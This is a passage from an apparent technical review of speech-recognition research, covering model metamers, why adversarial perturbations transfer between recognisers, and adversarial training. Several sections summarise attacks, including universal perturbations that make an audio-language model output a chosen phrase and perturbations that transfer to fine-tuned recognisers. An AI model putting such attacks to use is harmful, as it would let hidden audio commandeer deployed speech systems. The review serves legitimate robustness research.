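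A network can thus predict the brain's response to natural sounds fairly well while ignoring much of what people need to recognise a word. In ordinary recordings, the cues people use and the cues a network uses nearly always occur together, so either set is enough to predict the response. A metamer separates them because it has to preserve only the network's cues, but no metamers were played during the brain scans.

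### Why other models fail on the same sounds

Feather and colleagues gave each audio network's metamers to the other 16 to test whether all the networks trained on the same recordings had developed the same flaw. If they had, a metamer made for one network would sound like noise to people, but the other networks would still recognise it.

The other networks mostly failed where people failed. For each stage of each network, the researchers compared the average scores of the other networks and of human listeners, and found a strong correlation across 144 stages. In 2019, Feather and colleagues had already noticed that recognition by other models and by people deteriorated at roughly the same depth.

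They conclude that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. A word-recognition task has many possible solutions that work on ordinary speech. Each network learns one of them, along with its own set of irrelevant sounds that it happens to treat as equivalent to a word. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to other networks as well as to people, as one would expect if it removes some of these peculiarities.

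The correlation is slightly less impressive than it looks. Early-stage metamers are nearly copies of the original, so everyone recognises them, and many late-stage metamers are so noisy that hardly anyone does. This alone would produce a correlation across stages. The 17 networks also shared the same kind of cochleagram and training task. Feather and colleagues suggest that the shared cochleagram may be why metamers of the standard CochResNet50 transferred to other models better than those of its counterpart for images. Still, if the audio networks had shared many non-human invariances, they should have recognised many sounds that people couldn't, and the strong correlation makes that unlikely.

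People might also have individual peculiarities. A sound that one person's brain treats as identical to "market" might be noise to everyone else, but nobody can synthesise human metamers to check. If people do have such peculiarities, failing the test would not distinguish machines from people. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced their networks' peculiarities, so a recognition system doesn't need to have them. This is a good reason to think the networks can be improved, but only indirect evidence about people.

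### Matching several models at once

If metamers are hard to recognise because of each model's peculiarities, a metamer that matches several models at once should be easier to recognise, because models will rarely share the same peculiarities. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this with images in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). They adjusted each image to match one network for ten steps, then the next for ten steps, and kept cycling through the group.

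Other models recognised late-stage metamers made with a group of four convolutional networks about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most previous experiments. This supports the idea that the peculiarities differ between models. But accuracy was only 48% for early-stage metamers, which are normally close to the original picture, so the method seems to have made those worse.

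Combining models did not work for every design. When Lukas and colleagues combined four standard transformers, the late-stage pictures did not look natural, and other models could not recognise them. Perhaps transformers share some invariances that other networks lack, in which case combining them would not help. The procedure may also have matched the transformers less well. The result matters for speech because recognisers like Whisper and HuBERT rely on transformer layers, but a finding about pictures can't establish how those systems behave.

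Lukas and colleagues describe the metamers from convolutional networks as more human-like, though their evidence comes from other models and computed measures of image quality. People would probably also find these pictures easier to recognize, since human and model recognition agreed closely in 2023. But that agreement was for metamers of single models, and a picture adjusted to suit four networks may be especially easy for similar networks to recognize.

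### Which results apply to sound

Much of the evidence about metamers comes from vision, and it is easy to assume that conclusions nobody has tested with sound also apply to hearing. The table covers the 2019 and 2023 experiments and the work on combined models.

| Question | Sound | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Do people fail on late-stage metamers of standard networks? | Yes, for two networks in 2023 | Yes, for ten networks in 2023 |
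| Does this also happen with far more training data? | Not tested | Yes, for five of those ten |
| Does it also happen when networks learn without labels? | Not tested | Yes, for four networks |
| Does reducing aliasing help? | Yes, except at the deepest layers | Yes, mostly at intermediate stages |
| Do other models tend to fail where people fail? | Yes, across 144 stages | Yes, across 219 stages |
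| Does matching several models at once help? | Not tested | Yes for convolutional networks, judged by other models |

The most important missing experiment is probably one on audio models that learn without labels. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 first learn from recordings without transcripts, which might produce more human-like features than training on word labels. Feather and colleagues tested learning without labels only on images, where it made little difference, and the training methods for sound are different. The four image networks learned by treating altered versions of the same picture as alike. Their late-stage metamers were still mostly unrecognisable, although some networks did better at intermediate stages.

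### How much the failure proves

Passing the metamer test is necessary but not sufficient for a model to share people's invariances. A model that fails can't be a complete account of how people recognise words, though the brain may still compute something similar to parts of it.

Feather and colleagues illustrate the last point with an older, hand-designed model of hearing that measures patterns in a sound's spectrogram and averages them over time. There is considerable evidence that people use such averages. They work well for steady sounds like rain, but they can't distinguish "cat" from "tack" because averaging destroys the order of the sounds. As expected, people could not recognise speech from metamers that matched only these averages. The brain may well compute them, but it must use something else to recognise words.

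The brain may also handle irrelevant information differently. A network trained only to name words can discard information about the speaker's voice, but people need to recognise both the words and the speaker. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may separate the two and keep both, and that training a network on several tasks might make it do the same. They did not test this in their 2023 experiments.

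Another limit is that the program doesn't sample evenly from all the sounds that match. It starts from noise and stops at a match it can reach, and some kinds of metamer may be easier to reach than others. The failures still count, because even one well-matched sound that people can't recognise is a disagreement between the network and human hearing. But uneven sampling could distort comparisons between networks if the program finds unrecognisable metamers more easily for one network than for another.

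Late-stage metamers are also unlike any sounds the networks were trained on. With natural sounds, the same kinds of network often behave much like people in hearing experiments, including tests of pitch and sound location. Someone who only wants accurate meeting transcripts could reasonably ignore the metamer results, but they matter more to anyone who uses a network as a substitute for a listener. Feather and colleagues warn that non-human invariances could hold back programs that enhance speech by optimising a model's response, since the program might find a sound that produces the desired response in the model but is no clearer to people. Schwarzer and colleagues had a similar problem with a computed measure of intelligibility.

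The most serious limitation is that both audio networks were small convolutional models, built to classify two seconds of clear speech as a single word from a fixed list. Neither had transformer layers or a decoder that produces sentences, and both were trained on far less data than a current recogniser. The results are strong evidence about these two networks but only suggestive about Whisper.

### Related work in 2025 and 2026

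Nobody appears to have repeated the listening test with a large speech recogniser since 2023. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process graphs (sets of items and the links between them). It describes the earlier speech results but adds no new ones.

*Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) reports that the internal responses of large speech models partly match people's judgements of how alike two speakers sound. The match varied with the model's configuration, and further training for a particular task affected how the model represented speakers. This is encouraging, but a model could match people's judgements well and still fail the metamer test, as the brain-scan comparison showed for natural sounds in general.

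*How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (2026) comes closer to the metamer method. It tests how well a decoder can reconstruct a recording from an embedding, the list of numbers that a model produces to summarise a sound. The decoder was trained on other audio, so it can fill gaps in the embedding with plausible sound, and much of a clear reconstruction may come from the decoder. Feather and colleagues deliberately gave their program no such help. When they added a preference for smooth pictures in one vision experiment, people recognised more of the metamers, but the metamers tended to match the network's activity less closely.

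Hearing scientists still use networks of the type that failed. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* describes networks that recognise words from a simulation of the signals an implant sends along the auditory nerve. The researchers acknowledge that this type of network still has "some significant discrepancies with humans". They trained at least three designs for each task and averaged the results, much as they would with several human participants. Averaging reduces the effect of any one network's quirks, but it can't correct an error that all the designs share.

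## Tests of what the added signal contains

A perturbation that changes a transcript may imitate a real pattern in the training recordings, exploit a quirk of one network, or contain speech cues too quiet for people to hear. Researchers have mostly tried to distinguish these possibilities by testing whether perturbations transfer between models. But transfer can have several causes, and the experiments that best separate those causes have used images rather than audio.

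### Accidents and predictive patterns

On one account, adversarial perturbations exploit accidental errors in a particular network. Training shapes how the network responds to recordings like those in its training data, but leaves its response to other waveforms largely to chance. An attacker with access to the network searches for a waveform close to the original recording that the network happens to misclassify. If so, a second network trained from a different random starting point should misclassify different waveforms, and the perturbation should affect it about as much as random noise does.

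Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed another explanation for adversarial examples in image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A classifier learns to use anything in the training images that predicts the correct label. Ears and a tail predict "dog", but so may faint patterns of pixels that mean nothing to people, and training does not favor the ears and tail over these patterns. A perturbation works by changing the faint patterns so that they predict a different label.

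They call a pattern useful if it tends to agree with the correct answer, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change allowed. Suppose there are two possible answers, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and let $f(x)$ be the strength of the pattern in input $x$, scaled to average zero. The two conditions are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma,$$

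where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs, $\Delta$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are positive numbers. On this account, attackers exploit patterns that meet the first condition but not the second.

Suppose a recogniser must tell "stop" ($y=1$) from "go" ($y=-1$). A faint hiss occurs in 95% of the "stop" recordings and 5% of the "go" recordings, and $f$ is 1 when the hiss is present and −1 when it isn't. The average of $y\,f(x)$ is then $0.95-0.05=0.9$, so the hiss predicts the word well. Adding or cancelling the hiss doesn't change the word heard by people who never noticed it, but it lets an attacker make $f$ disagree with the correct answer every time, which lowers the average to −1.

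Networks that learn from similar data should pick up many of the same patterns. If so, a perturbation that fools one network should also fool another, and should often push it towards the same wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, says this finally explains why perturbations transfer between networks with different designs and training data.

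### The experiments on images

Ilyas and colleagues tested their account by training a classifier on pictures that looked mislabelled. They altered each picture slightly so that an existing classifier gave it a wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

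If the perturbations were only accidents of the first classifier, the second should have learned nothing from them about real cats. In fact it learned a great deal:

| Labels on the training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

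CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The fixed rule is the harder test because if every dog image is relabeled "cat", the visible dog also predicts that label during training, and a classifier that relied on it would mislabel ordinary dogs. The new classifier still did far better than chance.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that they mainly contained the patterns used by an adversarially trained classifier. A new classifier trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was much harder to fool than usual. This suggests that the weakness comes partly from the data and not only from the training method.

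The second result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and confirmed that a classifier can learn from the mislabelled pictures. But a classifier trained on the rebuilt pictures got only 2.0% of images right under a fairly strong attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that the rebuilt pictures still contained fragile patterns.

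Ilyas and colleagues also linked their account to transfer by training five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. They found that the designs that learned most from these pictures were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the original classifier. Preetum Nakkiran deliberately made perturbations that did not transfer, and a classifier could not learn from them to recognise ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some perturbations therefore fool a classifier without containing features useful for recognising images.

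Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is by checking whether each perturbation also affected four other copies of the attacked network, trained from different random starting points. Very small perturbations often did not affect the copies, which suggests that these perturbations relied on an accident of the attacked network. Larger perturbations mostly affected the copies as well. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuous spectrum.

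They also found that perturbations designed not to transfer were more fragile than ordinary ones. They slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the adversarial images, the same kinds of changes used in the network's training. The network still gave the attacker's label to 95% of the ordinary adversarial images, but it returned to the original label for 86% of the non-transferring ones.

This may also apply to audio. The examples that faint noise or rounding could spoil came from attacks that kept the added sound as faint as possible, the kind in which Crawford and colleagues found the most accidents. But any example that only just produces the chosen text will be fragile, whatever the added sound contains.

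### Other reasons for transfer

A perturbation can transfer without containing a predictive pattern of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe. If it contained ordinary speech at a level people can't hear, any recogniser sensitive enough to pick it up would respond to it. A perturbation may also transfer because two models share early processing, and so share a flaw in how they turn sound into numbers.

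Sometimes one model is a modified copy of the other. Many organisations fine-tune a public speech recogniser, meaning they train it further on their own recordings. *TransferBreaker* reports that perturbations made for the public model raised the average word error rate of fine-tuned copies from 16.4% to 92.6%. The tests covered four large recognisers and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), and the effect persisted after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. This is a serious security problem, but it is weak evidence for either account because the copies start from the public model's weights and could share its accidental quirks.

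Untargeted attacks raise a further difficulty, because any sufficiently loud noise makes any recogniser worse. To show that something specific to the perturbation has transferred to a second model, researchers have to compare its effect on that model with the effect of random noise of the same strength. Targeted attacks mostly avoid this problem, since random noise is very unlikely to make a recogniser output the sentence the attacker chose.

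Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because two networks can learn different clues from the same recordings, as the metamer experiments suggested. Even if all the clues are predictive, a perturbation that alters the first network's clues could leave the second's intact.

### Early recognisers and universal perturbations

Until about 2022, targeted attacks on speech recognisers rarely transferred from one model to another. Karla Markert of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, noted in an overview that transfer was far less common for speech than for images. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2021) reported a 0% success rate for transfer between DeepSpeech2 recognisers, even when they were trained with the same settings.

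This failure to transfer is hard to explain on the predictive-pattern account, because models with the same design and training data should have learned similar patterns. The rate counted individual words, so a requirement that the whole sentence be right doesn't fully explain the failure. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) later identified several obstacles to transfer, including the recurrent design of such networks and their many possible outputs.

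Untargeted attacks did better. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) found a single nine-second signal that disrupted DeepSpeech when added to almost any recording. They counted an attack as successful if the number of letters it changed in the transcript was more than half the transcript's length. With its peak about 32 decibels below that of the speech, the measure Carlini and Wagner used, the signal succeeded on 89% of recordings not used to design it.

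They then tried the same signals on a recogniser with a different design, based on a network called WaveNet:

| Loudness relative to the speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on the WaveNet recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| −38 dB | 72% | 27% |
| −36 dB | 80% | 31% |
| −32 dB | 89% | 42% |
| −30 dB | 88% | 63% |

Some of the effect clearly carried over to the WaveNet recogniser. But Neekhara and colleagues compared their signals with random noise only on DeepSpeech, where the noise did much less damage. They didn't run that comparison on WaveNet, so we can't tell how much of the last column is due to general sensitivity to noise. The steep rise with loudness makes that explanation more plausible.

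A universal perturbation can't depend on the details of one recording, but it could still exploit an accident of the network, such as a single blind spot that affects nearly every input. Neekhara and colleagues attribute their result to regularities in the shape of the boundaries between the network's answers, without saying whether these reflect anything in real speech. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) extends the idea to classifiers of city noises and spoken commands, with both targeted and untargeted versions.

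### Transfer between self-supervised recognisers

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) reported the first substantial targeted transfer at a low noise level. They studied recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn to predict hidden parts of a recording from the rest (self-supervised pretraining) before they learn to transcribe.

They altered 85 audiobook sentences, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, and gave each a different sentence as its target. They used three models in making the perturbations and tested the results on 12 others. Their targeted success rate is

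$$\max(1-\text{WER},\,0),$$

where WER is the word error rate measured against the attacker's sentence. If the target has ten words and the recogniser gets two of them wrong, the rate is 80%. Their best-known figure, about 80%, therefore means that roughly four-fifths of the attacker's words came through. It doesn't mean that four-fifths of the sentences were perfect.

| Recognisers tested | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
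|---|---|---|
| Six with self-supervised pretraining on audiobooks | 50–81% | 100% |
| WavLM, pretrained on audiobooks and other speech | 22% | 100% |
| A wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained only on Common Voice | 20% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The six most vulnerable models were trained on the same kind of audiobook recordings as the models used to make the attack. A model pretrained only on read sentences from Common Voice was much less vulnerable. We would expect this if the perturbations exploited patterns in the training data, including some specific to audiobooks, but a single model pretrained only on other data is weak evidence.

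The perturbations couldn't make the four models in the last row write the chosen words, but they still made most of the transcript wrong. Ordinary noise at 30 decibels should cause far fewer errors. These models probably share some weaknesses with the pretrained ones, but not enough for an attacker to control the text.

### What the ablation shows

Olivier and colleagues then tested whether pretraining matters by comparing versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without it. They measured success by matching letters instead of words. Two unrelated sentences can match on 15% to 20% of their letters, so low figures mean little. The networks in the table all learned to transcribe from the same 960 hours of speech.

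| Network used to make the perturbation | Success on other pretrained networks | Success on other networks without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 25–47% | 7–11% |
| Not pretrained | 2–3% | 19–23% |

All these networks have the same basic design, so a shared design alone can't cause the transfer. The result also counts against the idea that the perturbations were just faint ordinary speech, because a network without pretraining should be able to pick up such speech too, unless pretraining makes recognisers much more sensitive to quiet sounds.

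The networks without pretraining were also less accurate, getting 9% to 11% of words wrong on clean speech compared with 2% to 3% for the pretrained ones, so accuracy might have explained the difference in results. Olivier and colleagues added pretrained networks that had learned to transcribe from only one or ten hours of speech and got 24.5% and 11.1% of words wrong, respectively. Perturbations made with two larger, separately pretrained networks still reached 37% to 43% on these, so low accuracy doesn't protect a network.

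The pretrained network with ten hours of transcribed speech was a poor source of attacks, which reached only 6% and 13% on the two larger networks. Inaccurate networks may be poor sources whether or not they are pretrained. Olivier and colleagues conclude that both the source and the attacked model must be pretrained, but their evidence is much stronger for the attacked model.

### Why pretraining might matter

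Their explanation builds on the account of Ilyas and colleagues. A network needs only some of the available clues to transcribe speech. Low and high frequencies carry much of the same information, and people can follow speech with most frequencies removed. Two networks trained only to transcribe may therefore learn quite different features. Predicting the sound itself is more demanding, so pretraining on that task should make every network learn nearly all the clues, and their features would then overlap.

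The more an attacker demands, the more overlap the attack should need. Changing one label might require only a few shared features, whereas producing a whole sentence would require many. In one of two tests of this idea, Olivier and colleagues attacked an image classifier, aiming for a particular ranking of the most likely labels instead of a single label. When they specified only the top label, more than 30% of attacks transferred. As they specified more of the ranking, transfer fell close to the 10% expected by chance, although the attacks still worked on the original model more than 95% of the time.

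For speech, the researchers made the task easier by training five small recognisers without self-supervised pretraining and trying only to make them add the word "But" at the start of a sentence. On average, 18% of these attacks transferred, whereas no words transferred in the earlier DeepSpeech2 experiments. The designs differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result makes the 0% figure less damaging to the predictive-pattern account, because two models could share some patterns without sharing enough to reproduce a sentence.

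Neither test measured whether pretrained networks share more features. Olivier and colleagues call this a hypothesis and say it would be hard to verify. The hypothesis also differs from the original account by Ilyas and colleagues, who wrote about patterns that predict the correct label. A pretrained network instead learns patterns that predict missing sound. Some of these may help to identify words, and others may reflect the microphone, the room or the speaker's voice.

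The feature-overlap explanation is probably at least partly right, because pretraining and the choice of data both affected transfer as it predicts.

 The untested step is whether the shared features are the ones that help a recogniser identify words.

### Transfer within and between model families in 2026

More recent work supports the idea that similar recognisers share weaknesses, but it also shows limits to this. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied an untargeted attack on live speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. The attack must prepare its perturbation before the speaker says the words it will disrupt. Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised its word error rate from 2% to between 21% and 36%, depending on how much speech came first. White noise of the same strength changed the rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

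The same perturbations raised HuBERT's error rate to between 9% and 19%. Perturbations made for HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate to between 4% and 12%. White noise had almost no effect on wav2vec 2.0, so loudness alone can't explain that transfer.

Xie and colleagues also tried four variants of the attack on a small version of Whisper, but its error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the 4% it had on clean speech. They point out that Whisper starts from a spectrogram instead of the raw waveform, uses surrounding text to correct doubtful sounds, and was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Any of these differences could explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

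Some alterations do transfer between model families. Liao and colleagues used Whisper to make vocoder-based alterations that misled HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, so transfer seems to depend on the kind of alteration as well as on the models.

Xie and colleagues also found that perturbations developed on audiobooks and on Common Voice recordings did similar damage to wav2vec 2.0. They conclude that the attack exploits properties of the recogniser and not of a particular set of recordings. This conclusion is compatible with both accounts, because the recogniser might have acquired those properties by accident or by learning real patterns during its training.

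### Attacks on the sound encoders of audio-language models

An audio-language model can transcribe a recording and answer questions about it. It typically has an encoder that turns sound into internal features, a projector that converts these into a form a language model can use, and the language model itself (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*). Several products may use the same public encoder, so a weakness in it could affect them all.

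Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, made universal perturbations for Qwen2-Audio using only its encoder, which comes from Whisper. They designed each one to make the model output a chosen phrase regardless of what the speaker said. On three speech datasets not used in the design, average success ranged from 73% to 93% depending on the phrase. Random noise with the same amplitude limit never worked.

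A signal that yields the same phrase with thousands of different speakers can't depend on the details of any one recording. In that respect it is more like a self-contained message than the perturbations of Zhang and colleagues, which lost nearly all their effect when shifted in time. The message might consist of patterns that only the encoder responds to, or of faint speech. Faint speech is a real possibility because Ziv and colleagues designed the perturbations to reproduce the encoder's response to a spoken version of the phrase. Playing the perturbation alone to listeners would help to check this.

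They argue that such attacks could also work on other systems with the same encoder, but they tested only one model. Even if the attacks did work on those systems, the cause might be the shared weights, as with the fine-tuned recognisers.

Models with different encoders provide a better test. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, attacked three models that take sound, video and text, changing only the sound. Their strongest attack on one of them, VideoLLAMA2, made it get 96% of the questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. They report that transfer between models was limited:

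| Model used to make the perturbation | VideoLLAMA2 | Qwen 2.5 Omni | Qwen 3 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLAMA2 | 10.3% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 2.0% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 1.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |

The figures are the share of correct answers that became wrong. They come from a much weaker attack than the one that reached 96%. It rarely succeeded even on the model it was made for, so there was little success to transfer. Perturbations made for Qwen 3 Omni were nearly as effective on Qwen 2.5 Omni (3.8% against 4.4%), which does not suggest that the two models have nothing in common.

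Hussain and colleagues also measured how far a stronger attack moved the encoders' responses, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change in direction. The score fell to 0.50 for the encoder they attacked, VideoLLAMA2's, and stayed at 0.62 or above for the others. They conclude that the perturbations exploit the particular geometry of one encoder. That is plausible, but 0.62 may still reflect a substantial disturbance, and it would be useful to compare these scores with those for random noise of the same strength.

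The added sound was often loud. In the attack on the encoder, it had about one and a half times the power of the original sound. Hussain and colleagues call the distortion low based on a computed score, which is hard to accept without a listening test. When they tested their perturbations on Whisper, the most distorted ones caused the most errors, and they conclude that Whisper responded mainly to the amount of distortion. Someone who looked only at the success rate, which was above 97% in the worst cases, might have mistaken this effect for transfer.

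### The missing experiment on speech

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the main experiments of Ilyas and colleagues with sound. The first would be more informative. Researchers would train a new recogniser on recordings whose labels match only the perturbations, then test it on ordinary speech. If it recognised ordinary words, the perturbations must have contained something that really accompanies those words. If it learned nothing, the perturbations probably just exploited quirks of the original recogniser.

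A recogniser could also do well on ordinary speech because it had learned from ordinary speech cues hidden below the masking threshold, which would be much less surprising. To check for this, researchers would need to play the perturbations alone to listeners and give them a short list of possible words, which Schönherr and colleagues' listeners did not have.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* that a frequency band's apparent importance can depend on how researchers divide the spectrum, so studying the perturbation's frequencies is not an easy substitute.

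The experiment would probably give different results for different perturbations. In images, Crawford and colleagues found both accidental perturbations and ones that contain shared patterns, and the audio results suggest the same. The faint, fragile perturbations that failed to transfer between DeepSpeech2 models look like accidents, while those that transferred whole phrases between pretrained recognisers are harder to explain without shared patterns. A test on speech would therefore need to cover a range of noise levels and include recognisers with and without pretraining.

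## Comparisons of models trained with and without adversarial examples

If recognisers make mistakes because they rely on faint patterns that people never hear, training them to ignore those patterns should push them towards other features, perhaps the ones people use. Researchers can test this by comparing two copies of a network, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained on adversarial examples paired with the correct answers. The second method, adversarial training, began as a defence against attacks, but the comparison is also one of the few controlled ways to find out whether robust training brings a machine's hearing closer to ours.

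### The worst case for each recording

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In this formula, $x$ is a recording, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is all the numbers in the network that training can adjust. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause for this network on this recording, using a perturbation $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over recordings drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the source of the training data. The outer minimum means that training chooses $\theta$ to make that average as low as possible.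 If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only silence, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

In adversarial training, a program takes a batch of recordings, searches for perturbations that cause errors, adjusts the network to give the right answers anyway, and moves on to the next batch. This is slow because the network changes with each batch, so the search has to start again.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. To test an approximate search, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs reached similar losses, so this type of search probably doesn't miss a much higher one. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack.

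The earlier example, in which a faint hiss helps to tell "stop" from "go", shows how the formula might affect a recogniser's features. A network that relies on the hiss gets 5% of ordinary recordings wrong, or all of them if an attacker can add or cancel the hiss. Suppose the vowel identifies the word in only 90% of recordings, and no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ is strong enough to alter it. A network that relies on the vowel then gets 10% wrong with or without an attacker. Ordinary training therefore favours the hiss (5% against 10%), while adversarial training favours the vowel (10% against 100%). The network that relies on the vowel is more like a human listener, but it makes twice as many mistakes on ordinary recordings.

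Human judgment affects the formula only through the labels and the choice of $\mathcal{S}$. If $\mathcal{S}$ includes a change that makes listeners hear "go" instead of "stop", the network is still trained to output "stop". Mądry and colleagues limited how far each pixel could change and called better measures of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

### Why image research raised expectations

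Experiments on pictures suggested that adversarial training makes classifiers rely more on the features people use. In *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) altered a photograph of a bird to push two versions of a classifier towards the answer "ship", allowing larger and larger changes. With the ordinary version, the picture still looked like a bird covered in noise, while with the adversarially trained version it gradually turned into something people could recognise as a ship.

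The second classifier may identify a ship by the same features that we do. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) described this idea as unconfirmed, though they noted that a great deal of research already relied on it.

Helland and VanHoudnos offer an explanation based on an approximation for small perturbations. If the attacker can change each number in the input by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss is roughly

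$$L(x) + \varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Each term in the sum measures how steeply the loss changes when one number in the input changes slightly. Adversarial training therefore rewards correct answers, as ordinary training does, but also penalises answers that change steeply when the input changes slightly. Helland and VanHoudnos argue that these two effects together are enough to make perturbations recognisable. They support this with example pictures but did not test them on viewers.

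Under the same approximation, random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker. Two seconds of audio, measured 20,000 times a second, contain 40,000 numbers. If the loss depends equally on all of them, a crafted perturbation changes each one in the direction that increases the loss, and the effects add up to 40,000 units. Random changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about $\sqrt{40{,}000} = 200$. The crafted perturbation would be 200 times as damaging as noise of the same size. Real networks don't respond this simply, as Carlini and Wagner found when single-step attacks on DeepSpeech failed, but the gap is large enough to matter for training.

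Adversarial training is not guaranteed to reduce excess invariance. A network that answered "market" to every sound would never fail on an altered recording of "market", but it would treat all sounds as the same. Real networks can also become too invariant. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that image classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter what people see but not the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues' digit classifier kept its answers when digits were changed into different ones. They attribute such failures partly to standard datasets, which contain features that predict the label too robustly, so a network can rely on those features and ignore details that matter to people.

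### Metamers of adversarially trained networks

There were reasons to expect adversarial training either to help or to make things worse. Feather and colleagues tested it with metamers, sounds built to produce the same response in a network as a natural recording. They trained new versions of the two designs from their main audio experiment, three of CochResNet50 and two of CochCNN9, on perturbed waveforms with different limits on the perturbation. For each design, 20 people took the same 793-word test as before.

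In four of the five cases, people recognised more metamers from the adversarially trained network than from the ordinary one. The exception was a version of CochResNet50, which showed no detectable benefit. Adversarial training had helped CochResNet50 when the limit on perturbation size was half as large, and it had helped CochCNN9 at the full limit, so neither the network design nor the limit alone explains the exception.

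Feather and colleagues also trained networks on random perturbations of the same types and sizes as the adversarial ones. In every comparison, people recognised fewer metamers from these networks than from the matching adversarially trained networks. The benefit therefore depended on aiming perturbations at the network's own weaknesses, not simply on making the training recordings more varied.

They also trained networks by perturbing the cochleagram, the output of the simulated ear, instead of the sound itself. For both designs, people recognised more metamers from these networks than from the ones trained on waveform perturbations. The improvement over the ordinary networks was also much clearer statistically, and random changes to the cochleagram again did not produce it.

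One possible reason is compression. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021), a related study from the same laboratory, used a cochleagram that raises the strength of each frequency band to the power 0.3 to approximate the ear. Adding 10 units to a band at 100 then changes the cochleagram about 24 times as much as adding 10 units to a band at 10,000. If the later networks used similar compression, a fixed limit on changes to the cochleagram allowed more added sound where the speech was already loud, which is where people are least likely to notice it. A fixed limit on changes to the waveform does not vary with loudness. But the two limits have no common scale, so the cochleagram perturbations may simply have been stronger.

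The gap between people and networks remained large. Many late-stage metamers were still unrecognisable after either kind of adversarial training, and people recognised those from every network less well than natural speech. In the matching image experiments, people recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained networks better than those from the ordinary ones, but the short list of categories inflated the scores by making guessing easier.

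These gains are compatible with Jacobsen's finding that robust classifiers can be more invariant than ordinary ones. Jacobsen's attacks searched for misleading changes close to a natural picture, whereas a metamer starts as noise and can end up far from the recording it matches. Adversarial training may make a network ignore a few more meaningful changes near each recording, while stopping it from treating many stranger, more distant sounds as equivalent to that recording.

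### Robustness and recognisability come apart

Across 17 audio networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between resistance to waveform attacks and people's recognition of late-stage metamers. The correlation arose mainly because adversarially trained networks tended to score higher on both measures than the other networks. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, there was no obvious relationship between the two measures, although one would be expected if robustness itself made metamers recognisable.

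With so few audio networks in that group, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. For images, Feather and colleagues tested 25 adversarially trained networks that varied considerably in robustness. The correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, so there may be a modest relationship or none.

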